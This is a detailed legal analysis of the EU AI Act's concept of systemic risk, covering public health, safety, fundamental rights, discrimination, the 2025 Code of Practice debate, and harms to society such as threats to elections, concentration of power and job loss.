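Suppose attackers use a frontier model to break into the control systems of a regional electricity network and cut the power for four days. Hospitals switch to diesel generators, but some have fuel for only one day. Those hospitals cancel operations, move intensive-care patients and finally close. People who rely on breathing machines at home are in danger within hours.

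Public security is the obvious heading. Ukrow sets out the EU's list of essential services for the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes generating, transmitting and distributing electricity as well as providing healthcare. The attack therefore disrupts essential services twice, first directly and then through the hospitals. It is also a serious computer crime, which matters under *P.I.*

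The loss of power would not ordinarily count as a serious cross-border threat to health, because the 2022 regulation does not list cyber-attacks among the origins of such threats. Governments could still ask the EU's Health Security Committee to coordinate a response under Article 2(4), which allows this in exceptional emergencies when earlier public health measures have proved insufficient. Closing a region's hospitals does, however, plainly damage public health in the ordinary sense of Article 168. In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council describe health systems as dependent on sectors such as energy and transport.

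Safety applies as well, because individual patients suffer injury when their equipment fails.

Article 3(65) is not limited to direct effects. It covers effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", and recital 110 expressly includes chain reactions that could affect an entire city. It can therefore cover the harm to patients, even though attackers broke into the control room and the hospitals had too little diesel. Hospitals need electricity, so their closure is easy to foresee. It is harder to say whether a provider should also have foreseen, for example, that a particular drug factory would lose its only batch of an important medicine. The further down the chain a harm lies, the weaker the case for expecting a provider to include it.

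The scale of harm matters more for public security than for safety. If an attack cuts power to one clinic for twenty minutes and a patient dies, that is a grave safety failure but hardly a threat to public security. A provider that recorded the risk only as "public security: power cut" might test whether its model can open circuit breakers without assessing how long a region can manage without hospitals.

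### Accidents with machinery

In the third case, nobody intends any harm. A warehouse company uses a general-purpose model to direct its cranes and robotic vehicles. The model misreads an instruction, moves a load while people are underneath, and kills two workers.

This is a safety matter in the sense of product law, and would be even if the load crushed only an empty van. Such a failure would not ordinarily threaten public health or public security, but it could if the machinery were a valve in a chemical plant, where one wrong command could poison a town. Recital 110 lists major accidents and a model's capacity to control physical systems among systemic risks.

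Responsibility for such accidents is split between two sets of rules. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation. In recital 42, the European Parliament and Council say this avoids overlaps, and they require the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The change concerns high-risk AI systems, so the provider of the underlying model keeps its duties on systemic risk.

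The manufacturer and the model provider can also have different information. The manufacturer of a crane knows how much it lifts and who works near it, while the provider of a general-purpose model may not know that anyone has connected the model to a crane. Recital 2 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, narrows this gap slightly, because signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may build their models. But only the provider can see that an update has introduced the same error everywhere. If 3,000 warehouses use the model and the error causes one fatal accident per thousand sites each year, each manufacturer might see an isolated accident, while the provider could see three deaths with the same cause.

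Three deaths a year may be too few to have a significant impact on the EU market. They threaten a protected interest under the better reading of "safety", though not under a narrow one. On the better reading, the provider then has to check whether the accidents meet the other conditions, including whether a weaker model would have made the same mistake.

### Chatbots, mental harm and suicide

The hardest of the four cases involves people whose mental health worsens during long conversations with a chatbot. Some develop delusions that the chatbot encourages, and some harm or kill themselves.

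EU law recognises psychological injury. Recital 11 of the Digital Omnibus describes AI-made intimate images as a severe risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the European Parliament and Council mention serious and lasting psychological harm in connection with such images. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A single suicide to which a chatbot contributed is therefore a safety matter, even if no one can show a wider pattern.

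We need some idea of the problem's scale to call it a threat to public health. The following studies approach this in different ways, but none measures how many people chatbots have harmed.

OpenAI published the largest figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had around 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that the estimates are uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

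These figures count the troubled people who use ChatGPT but don't measure its effect on them. In the US federal government's annual health survey, about 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide during 2023. A service with hundreds of millions of users would therefore have many conversations about suicide even if it had never made anyone worse, and some of those conversations may have helped.

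In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients with mental illness*, psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026). They found 38 patients, about 0.07%, whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, including worse delusions and suicidal thoughts. The true share could be much higher, because doctors who never ask about chatbots may not learn that a patient uses them. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway.

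A large survey and an experiment both found that heavier users were worse off. Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed about 21,000 people and found that daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. Since they surveyed people at one point in time, they couldn't tell whether AI use made people depressed or depressed people used more AI.

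*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different types of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so this finding has the same weakness as the survey. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

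There is good evidence that a very large number of vulnerable people talk to chatbots, fair evidence that some of them come to harm, and poor evidence about how many do. This leaves open whether the harm should be classified as a risk to public health.

One view is that suicides linked to chatbots are not a public health harm, however many there are, because each is a private tragedy with its own history, often including illness, debt or a broken relationship, and nothing spreads from one user to the next. On this view, chatbot harm belongs under safety and perhaps fundamental rights.

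Article 168 counts against this view because it covers tobacco and alcohol, which also harm people one at a time, often after years of personal trouble. Epidemiology offers another reason to doubt it. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Suppose an update makes a chatbot slightly worse at responding to despair, and this leads one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate to attempt suicide each week. That would be 120 extra attempts weekly, or more than 6,000 a year. Comparing rates across the population might reveal the effect, which no doctor or family could detect from a single case.

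This suggests treating individual harms as a public health matter when they share a cause that someone can change for everyone at once, and when they are numerous enough to affect the health of a population. One such cause might be a model's tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, and neither does Article 3(65), although some other laws set thresholds for deaths or damage.

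Even if chatbot harm threatens public health, it may not be specific to the most advanced models. OpenAI's own comparison weakens the case for calling it a systemic risk. Clinicians judged that a version of GPT-5 from October 2025 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. If newer models are safer for each user, a provider can argue that the risk is falling as capabilities rise.

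The counter-argument is that total harm could grow even as each answer improves, because better models attract more users, store more information about them and hold their attention for longer. Recital 7 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, gives this some support. In it, signatories recognise the role of the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment, and agree to take account of current adoption trends when identifying systemic risks. This is a reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't prove that the risk is systemic. A proper investigation would compare rates of self-harm among similar people using different models. It would need both companies' records of who used which model and the records of injuries and deaths held by hospitals and public registries.

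## Fundamental rights

Fundamental rights are one of the five interests in Article 3(65), so the AI Act protects a job applicant whom a model rejects because of her surname, even though no hospital or public registry records an injury. In March 2025 the drafters of the Code proposed making most of the search for such harm optional, which started a public dispute.

### What the Charter covers

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, has 50 articles on rights and principles. The most relevant to AI models are probably respect for private life (Article 7), protection of personal data (Article 8), freedom of expression and information (Article 11) and non-discrimination (Article 21). Article 21 prohibits discrimination on any ground, including sex, race, ethnic origin, language, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

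The Charter also protects life and physical integrity, so someone who dies from an engineered pathogen suffers a rights harm too. On that reading, fundamental rights would cover nearly everything under public health and safety. A provider will find the category more useful for identifying harms that the others miss, such as unfair treatment, surveillance and censorship.

Article 1 of the Act describes the Charter's rights as including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. In its January 2024 note, the Council of the European Union called this a "high-level statement" and said that later references to risk were limited to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 3(65) also lists society as a whole, so providers don't have to treat damage to an election as a violation of each voter's rights.

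The Charter binds EU institutions, and governments when they apply EU law. It reaches companies mainly through other legislation, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's equality directives, although the Court of Justice sometimes applies it to private parties directly. For example, in *Egenberger* (2018) the Court let a job applicant rely on Article 21 against a church-affiliated employer. Whom the Charter binds doesn't much matter for a systemic-risk assessment, because Article 3(65) of the AI Act refers to "negative effects on" fundamental rights. A provider therefore has to consider what a police force or a bank might do with its model, even if the provider itself violates nobody's rights.

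### Interference without injury

A rights harm can occur without any damage. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a law interfered with privacy by making phone companies store records of everyone's calls, even if the information wasn't sensitive and no one had been inconvenienced. The severity of such a harm is hard to estimate because a provider can't count deaths or add up repair bills.

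An interference with a fundamental right can be lawful. Article 52 of the Charter allows limits on most rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and are a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Proportionality is often the main question in a rights case, but it does not arise for a public health harm such as an epidemic.

Discrimination law has its own proportionality test. If a model gives lower scores to applicants who have worked part-time, and most of them are women, that is indirect discrimination unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. An employer might be able to justify the criterion for a job on an oil rig but not for one in an accounts department. A provider that supplies the same model for both jobs can't tell in advance which low scores are unlawful.

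Treating someone worse expressly because of a protected characteristic is much harder to justify, even when the statistics are accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. A model that predicts risk accurately could therefore still discriminate.

Courts normally decide discrimination cases one person at a time, by asking whether an employer treated the applicant worse than it treated, or would have treated, someone else in a comparable position. Applicants rarely know how others were treated. In *Meister* (2012), an engineer was rejected twice for the same job and asked whether the company had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to know, though a court could take the company's silence into account. But a case doesn't always need an identified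 victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian door company had said publicly that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, and the Court treated the statement itself as direct discrimination. The ruling suggests that a discriminatory hiring policy can be unlawful before anyone identifies a person it excluded, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to test models.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) distinguishes injuries from rights violations in its rules on reporting serious incidents. One category covers serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and "an infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which does not have to be serious. A signatory has 15 days to report such an incident after learning that its model was involved. The signatory can start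 from a medical report if someone was injured, but for a rights violation somebody first has to work out whether an employer or bank, for example, had a lawful justification.

### When a rights harm becomes systemic

A single unlawful rejection is not a systemic risk, but many might be, depending on how many people they affect, how severely they affect each person, and whether they share a cause.

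Judging whether a harm to fundamental rights is systemic requires considering both how many people it affects and how severe it is. A model that gives ten million people slightly curter replies because of their dialect affects far more people than one that leads courts to jail 200 innocent defendants, but most people would rightly worry more about the defendants. But a single wrongful imprisonment, though extremely severe, isn't systemic. Hacker and colleagues require discrimination to affect substantial parts of protected groups across the EU. They also consider whether the harm can be reversed, whether it spreads through connected institutions, and whether its overall effect is greater than the sum of the individual cases.

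The harm can exceed the sum of the individual cases when they share a cause. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects one in five of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2^5, or 0.032%, so about three people get no offers. If all five employers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the total number of wrongful rejections is still 10,000, but they all fall on the same 2,000 people, who get no offers.

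An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same error rate in both cases. But if the 2,000 are mostly from one ethnic group, the shared model has excluded much of that group from a line of work. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because real employers write their own instructions for a model, advertise different jobs and often have a person check the results. The real effect approaches the calculated one as employers rely more on the same model's judgement.

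In lending, refusals can create a feedback loop. A person whom every bank refuses can't build a record of repaying loans, and the missing record gives banks another reason to refuse her. Correcting the model later won't give her the house or business she could have had. Hacker and colleagues point out that model updates can't undo the effects of systematic exclusion.

A sensible test would therefore require a shared cause and then weigh the number of people harmed against the severity of the harm to each. This fits Article 3(65) fairly well, because a flaw that spreads from one model into many companies' products is a good example of something "propagated at scale across the value chain". On this point, biased hiring fits the definition better than the pathogen does. An effect on the Union market can also be argued, at least by those who accept the indirect economic effects described earlier.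 The drafters and their critics disagreed over the remaining condition, that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

### The argument for an optional list

The first two drafts of the Code treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, which the AI Office published in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks "for potential consideration" (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), that list also contained privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images of children. Only the four risks that later became the specified systemic risks stayed compulsory.

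The legal argument for this was that systemic risks must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small, old models discriminate too, so discrimination didn't seem to qualify. The drafters also considered these risks "better addressed" by the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

There are also practical reasons for this position. Whether a rejection is discriminatory depends on the job, the other applicants and the employer's reasons, none of which a provider can see when it tests a model before release. A bank or employer can check its decisions against its own applicants. Testing also takes time and skilled staff, and a company that has to examine dozens of risks may examine all of them badly. After the Code was finished, its chairs wrote in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute that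 they still wanted the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to dangers specific to frontier AI.

The drafters may also have had commercial reasons. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported that a participant at a workshop for civil society groups spoke of reducing the requirements on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation.

### The reaction in March and April 2025

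On 18 March, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published a detailed reply, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT objected to the legal reading, to the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities, and to the reliance on other laws. It also argued that the draft would discourage providers from examining rights risks, because they could select such a risk for full assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

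A week later, eight people who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and the Council wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) said that making the assessment of rights risks voluntary "was never the intention" of the political agreement. They called the change "dangerous, undemocratic", said it created legal uncertainty, and urged Virkkunen to reject, if necessary, a code that kept it. The signatories came from the centre-right, liberal, social democratic and Green groups.

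Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Meyer he thought the United States was applying pressure and that giving in would never satisfy the Trump administration. He had also met the AI Office's experts and expected them to reconsider. Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, acknowledged the letter's points about the law's scope and welcomed its suggestions for improving the Code's language.

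In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT's European office, supported the negotiators. They argued that the Code should not follow AI companies' existing safety frameworks. They wrote that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited seriously tried to address human rights and child abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. They added that if these risks were optional, a provider that left out discrimination would also keep it out of the independent review, because outside evaluators would examine only the risks the provider had identified.

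Industry wanted a shorter, lighter Code. Fifteen European trade associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), and asked for further simplification without mentioning discrimination or privacy. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Microsoft asked for the compulsory list to contain only risks that a provider can assess by examining the model itself. Its German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry in Berlin on 8 April, according to *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. Microsoft proposed dropping harmful manipulation because manipulation depends on context and on how companies build the model into products. The same reasoning would exclude discrimination, which the paper doesn't discuss by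 name.

### What the Act's text supports

Benifei and colleagues accused the drafters of confusing which models the rules cover with which risks providers must assess. They argued that high-impact capabilities matter only for deciding whether a model is covered, and that the provider of a covered model must assess every risk to the five interests, regardless of its severity or significance. CDT similarly objected to a two-stage test in which the model must pass a threshold and each risk must then be specific to high-impact capabilities.

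This describes what the negotiators wanted better than it describes what they wrote. Article 3(65) says that a systemic *risk* is specific to high-impact capabilities, but the letter quotes the definition's list of interests and omits this condition. Courts give more weight to a law's text than to its negotiators' later explanations. Article 51 partly supports the letter, since it lets the Commission designate a model because of its impact. But the most likely reading of Article 3(65) compares levels of risk, so the provider of a designated model still has to ask whether advanced models make discrimination significantly more likely or more severe.

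Recital 110 gives the critics stronger support. It lists "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" and harm to privacy among the concerns it attributes to international approaches. It also includes "model fairness" among the influences on systemic risk. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace most of the recital to a code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima process. Caroli, who worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser, and her co-authors say the borrowing was deliberate.

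A recital can't add a duty that the articles leave out, and recital 110 says only that models "could" pose these risks. But the same recital also lists biological weapons and offensive hacking, and the drafters made those risks compulsory even though weaker models can give some help with them too. The drafters could answer that the newest models increase the danger of hacking much more than the danger of discrimination, but they would need evidence for that.

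CDT found another inconsistency. Providers must report serious incidents, which include infringements of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It would be strange to require a company to report a type of harm afterwards but not to look for it beforehand.

The third draft also treated rights risks as a single group, although some of them depend heavily on advanced capabilities. For example, a government that wanted to read the private messages of ten million people and pick out likely protesters used to need a huge staff of readers or a crude keyword filter. A model that can interpret slang, follow a conversation over months and connect an anonymous account with a named one makes such surveillance far cheaper and more accurate. An argument based on the biases of old models does not justify making assessment of that risk optional.

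### Whether bias grows with capability

CDT's main evidence on discrimination was a 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. Without mentioning race, they gave language models texts in African American English or standardised American English and asked what the speakers were like and which jobs suited them. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Larger models understood the dialect better and were less likely to express open racism, but they showed stronger hidden prejudice.

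The study showed that a model can become more capable and more prejudiced at the same time. It is weak evidence about current products, because the newest model tested was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Hacker and colleagues reviewed later evidence in 2026 and call the overall findings "mixed". They cite research in which implicit bias increased with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. They also cite work by Anthropic in which larger models, trained with feedback from people or from other models, showed less of some explicit biases. A large comparison found that bias depended on the model and the setting, and that greater size did not guarantee fairness.

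*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, suggests that the same model can pass a simple fairness test and fail one that more closely resembles real hiring. Karvonen and Marks added details such as a company's name, its culture and a strict limit on how many candidates could pass. The leading models they tested then favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. This is the opposite of the bias that most of the debate assumes. EU law protects white and male applicants too, so the direction of the bias is no defence for an employer.

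These studies mostly measure bias per answer or per decision, but the risk also depends on how many decisions people leave to the model. Suppose an older model disadvantages 3% of applicants from a minority group and handles 100,000 of their applications a year. A newer model disadvantages 1% but can read portfolios, interview candidates and write the shortlist, so employers let it handle a million. The number of people affected rises from 3,000 to 10,000, even though the newer model is less biased per decision.

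Hacker and colleagues use a similar argument to conclude that large-scale discrimination does count as a systemic risk. They argue that companies use the most advanced models for a wider range of tasks and that people trust these models more. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a cheap older model can have more users than the newest one. It is strongest when a new capability causes the extra use, as when employers delegate whole interviews that no earlier model could conduct. If employers buy more of the same CV screening because it has become cheaper, the case for calling the risk specific to advanced capabilities is much weaker.

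The evidence is enough to show that discrimination has something to do with advanced capabilities, but not that every frontier model makes it significantly worse. That favours a duty to investigate whether each model does so, which the third draft would have removed.

### Hiring and lending under other laws

The critics said less about the laws that best support the drafters' case. EU directives already prohibit employers from discriminating by sex, race, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, whether or not they use AI. Lenders may not discriminate by sex or race. If an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer or lender has to prove there was none. These laws bind the organisation that makes the decision, which usually has the best information about its reasons.

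But the directives have gaps. They don't stop a bank from discriminating by age, religion, disability or sexual orientation, although many national laws do. They also rely heavily on people complaining, and someone quietly rejected by the same model at five companies is unlikely to notice the pattern.

The AI Act classifies systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, risk management and human oversight. But the European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed these rules until 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The drafters' argument is therefore weaker for now, because when they referred to these rules in March 2025, the rules were due to apply in August 2026.

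Even when the high-risk rules apply, they mostly bind whoever supplies or uses the finished system. CDT gave several reasons why this may not be enough:

- The supplier of a hiring tool must deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information, but it may be unable to remove a bias in the underlying model.
- The duty to examine training data for bias reaches the model's provider only if that company also provides the high-risk system.
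- The draft Code did not require model providers to tell their customers what they had done to detect bias.

According to a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, public authorities must assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before using it, as must those who use such systems to evaluate creditworthiness or insurance prices. A bank that scores borrowers therefore has to make the assessment, but an ordinary private employer that screens applicants does not.

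The 2026 amendments help a little. The new wording of Article 25 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the company whose AI model it uses, covering the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. Article 4a also lets model providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union added that this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so it makes testing easier only for providers that choose to do it.

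The other laws that the drafters named are less useful here. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about people, and in *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice protected borrowers by applying that restriction to a credit agency whose scores lenders relied on heavily. But the GDPR applies to an AI model only if the model contains personal data, which the EU's data protection authorities want to decide case by case. The DSA requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights, but only for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It doesn't cover a company that sells a model to recruiters and has no such service. The DMA covers only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and CDT points out that it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

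Other laws therefore deal with much of the harm after an employer or bank has caused it. They do much less to make the model's provider look for a flaw that will pass to all its customers, though only the provider is in a position to find that flaw before the customers do.

### What the final Code restored

The final Code, published in July 2025, no longer describes risks to fundamental rights as optional. Signatories must consider them when they list what their models might do, and must draw on the Code's examples. These include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, as well as sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented. The Code also lists "discriminatory bias" and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" among the sources of systemic risk.

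Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, so a signatory can still drop it by deciding that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. A signatory that keeps discrimination on its own list doesn't have to define risk tiers where they are unsuitable. That flexibility is sensible because no one has a good answer to what level of capability makes discrimination unacceptable. A limit on the difference in interview rates between groups would probably work better.

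Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the result as a "compromise" and a first level of protection but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

Hacker and colleagues are more critical and describe a "fundamental rights gap". They find fundamental rights "conspicuously absent" from the specified risks. They accept that the general identification process could still cover these rights, but are unsure whether providers and the AI Office will use it for discrimination or hallucinations.

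The size of the gap will depend on which reasons the AI Office accepts for dropping a risk. Under the text published by the European Commission, signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. For discrimination, a good record would include an estimate of how many more decisions employers will hand over to the new model, and tests in which the new model and older ones are used to assess the same CVs under realistic instructions, with only the names changed. Noting that older models also discriminate would not be enough, because the new model could still make the problem worse.

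## Society as a whole

Fundamental rights belong to individuals, so a provider that has checked its model against the whole Charter may still miss damage to things people hold in common, such as fair elections or trustworthy courts. Article 3(65) covers this damage with its last item, "society as a whole", a residual category for harms that the other items miss. How much it covers depends on whether a society can suffer harm that its members don't suffer individually.

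### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, argues that it can. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts harms by whose interest suffers. One example, a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with people of colour, can produce all three kinds:

- Individual harm: police stop a particular man because the system matched him with someone else's photograph.
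- Collective harm: the sum of such harms to all the people of colour whom the system scans, even if they are strangers to each other.
- Societal harm: damage to the interest that everyone has, including people whom the system never scans, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

A harm of any size is societal rather than collective if compensating every victim would leave much of it unrepaired. If faulty billing software overcharges ten million customers by €5 each, the harm is collective, because refunds totalling €50 million would repair nearly all of it. The harm from wrongful police stops is partly societal, because compensating every man who was wrongly stopped would not restore other people's confidence in equal treatment.

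Smuha illustrates harm to the rule of law with officials who rely on an opaque AI system to decide, say, who receives welfare benefits. A person wrongly refused benefits may be able to appeal. But if officials can no longer judge whether the system applies the law correctly, nobody is properly accountable for its decisions, which also affects people who never claim a benefit.

Smuha's account doesn't depend on society having interests apart from those of its members, because the interest in equal treatment belongs to people other than those whose faces the system scanned. But since harm to society is still harm to people, the same harm could be counted twice. A provider that has already counted the wrongful stops as harm to fundamental rights shouldn't add them again under society as a whole.

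The Act is wider than Smuha's definition in one respect, because it refers to "negative effects", which need not be wrongful. This matters for harm caused by the combined effect of many individually lawful design decisions, the subject of *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium). For example, millions of recommendations by an AI system might do damage by pushing a population in the same direction, even though a single recommendation does none.

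### Four criteria for systemic harm

Hacker and colleagues compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew four criteria from them. A bank run illustrates all four:

- Scale: the harm affects a large part of the system, as when depositors all over a country withdraw their money.
- Collective harm: an institution stops working, which is worse than the sum of individual losses. Sound businesses can't borrow, even if they had no money in the failed banks.
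- Irreversibility: the damage is hard or impossible to undo, since the businesses that closed don't reopen when the panic ends.
- Complexity: connections between the parts spread the harm in ways that nobody can fully predict.

Their "collective harm" is close to Smuha's "societal harm", not to Smuha's "collective harm". It is the most useful of the four for identifying damage to society as a whole, because an epidemic or a long power cut can meet the other three. The Code lists characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic, including wide reach, chain reactions and difficulty of reversal. This list, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, has no equivalent of their "collective harm", so a provider using it could overlook the feature that matters most here.

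### Democracy and concentrated power

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) groups the risks found in a review of 86 academic documents into 13 categories, without judging how plausible they are. Four of the categories (warfare, security, discrimination and fundamental rights) fit easily under public security or fundamental rights. Six others (democracy, power, the economy, the environment, harms to non-humans, and information) fit only partly under the first four headings. The Code mentions all six in some form among its examples.

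Damage to democracy harms both the voters who are misled and everyone else who has to live under the result. The Charter covers only part of this harm. Articles 39 and 40 protect the right to vote in European Parliament and municipal elections, but not in elections to national parliaments. Even where the right applies, a person who reads a misleading message and then votes freely has probably not lost it. Public security covers attacks on the functioning of institutions, such as hacking the computers that count votes. It fits less well when the institutions still function but the election is no longer fair.

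The effect on each voter can be tiny and still change the result of an election. If ten million people vote and the margin is 50,000, just over 25,000 people changing sides, about one voter in 400, would reverse the result. None of them could prove that they would otherwise have voted differently. Kommerskollegium cites an experiment published in 2012 by Robert Bond and colleagues, who showed voting reminders to 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections and estimated that the messages produced about 340,000 extra votes. The experiment is evidence that small influences add up, but it tested messages that encouraged people to vote, so it doesn't show that AI has distorted an election.

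Signatories already have to assess harmful manipulation as a specified risk, but AI can also harm democracy without anyone manipulating people or doing anything else wrong. For example, if a public consultation that used to attract 500 letters receives 500,000 sincere, AI-written ones, officials may stop reading them, and people would then lose a way of being heard.

Concentration of power is harder to classify. Uuk and colleagues define it as the concentration of military, economic or political power in those who possess or control AI. It harms people who lose the ability to object, compete or vote someone out. Competition law covers a company's power over a market, fundamental rights cover a government silencing its critics, and public security covers a coup. None of the three clearly covers the earlier stage, when the checks on power have gone but nobody has yet abused that power.

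A president who wants to ignore an election result currently needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI models could do most of their work, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse. This risk would be specific to high-impact capabilities, because weaker models can't replace a ministry's staff. But the Act doesn't specify when concentration of power becomes harmful, and a company may dominate a market simply because its product is better. A sensible test would be whether other people could still stop or replace whoever holds the power.

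The provider also has a conflict of interest, because it may be the one gaining power. A company that has to decide whether its own success threatens society has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't. Outside evaluators can help by testing what the model can do, but those tests won't show how much influence the company has over a government.

### Jobs and economic security

The phrase "economic security", which appears in recital 110 and in the Code, can have two meanings. In the EU's 2023 economic security strategy, it mainly means protecting countries against fragile supply chains, leaks of sensitive technology and foreign governments that exploit economic dependence. An example of a risk in this sense is that European hospitals come to rely on a model that a foreign supplier can switch off. Uuk and colleagues' category is broader and includes large effects on the labour market, greater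 inequality and financial instability.

Other headings cover only part of the harm from mass redundancies. The Charter protects the freedom to choose an occupation (Article 15) and protects workers against unjustified dismissal (Article 30), but it gives nobody a right to keep a job that the employer no longer needs. Unemployment can also make people ill, which falls under public health. Society as a whole covers the remaining harm, the strain on things that everyone shares, such as unemployment insurance, the tax base and the life of towns that depend on one industry. This strain depends partly on speed, because a country that can retrain 50,000 accountants over ten years may be unable to do it in one. The literature that Uuk and colleagues review includes the risk that unemployment will rise faster than society can reasonably adjust.

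This risk would easily have a significant impact on the Union market. It is harder to call that impact negative overall, because those accountants' clients now pay less. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act's classification of AI systems weighs potential harm against a system's purpose. If the same approach applied to models, a provider would have to weigh cheaper accounts against lost careers. People disagree about how to weigh these for political reasons, and better testing of the model won't settle the disagreement.

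### Environmental harm and animals

Environmental damage harms people alive today, future generations and ecosystems. Public health covers much of the injury to people from pollution or heat, and courts sometimes treat climate change as a human rights issue. Smuha mentions the 2019 *Urgenda* case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights to uphold an order that the state cut its emissions. Neither category covers the loss of a wetland that nobody lives near, unless it eventually affects people's health or rights.

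Hacker and colleagues tested AI's energy and water use against the definition of systemic risk in the Act and concluded that it qualifies. Their argument has three steps:

1. Environmental damage is a recognised type of harm, since it is among the Code's examples.
2. Less advanced models also use energy and water, but the most advanced use disproportionately more, especially "reasoning" models, which do far more computing before they answer. The risk is therefore specific to high-impact capabilities.
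3. Climate change affects the Union market in ways that the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank have documented.

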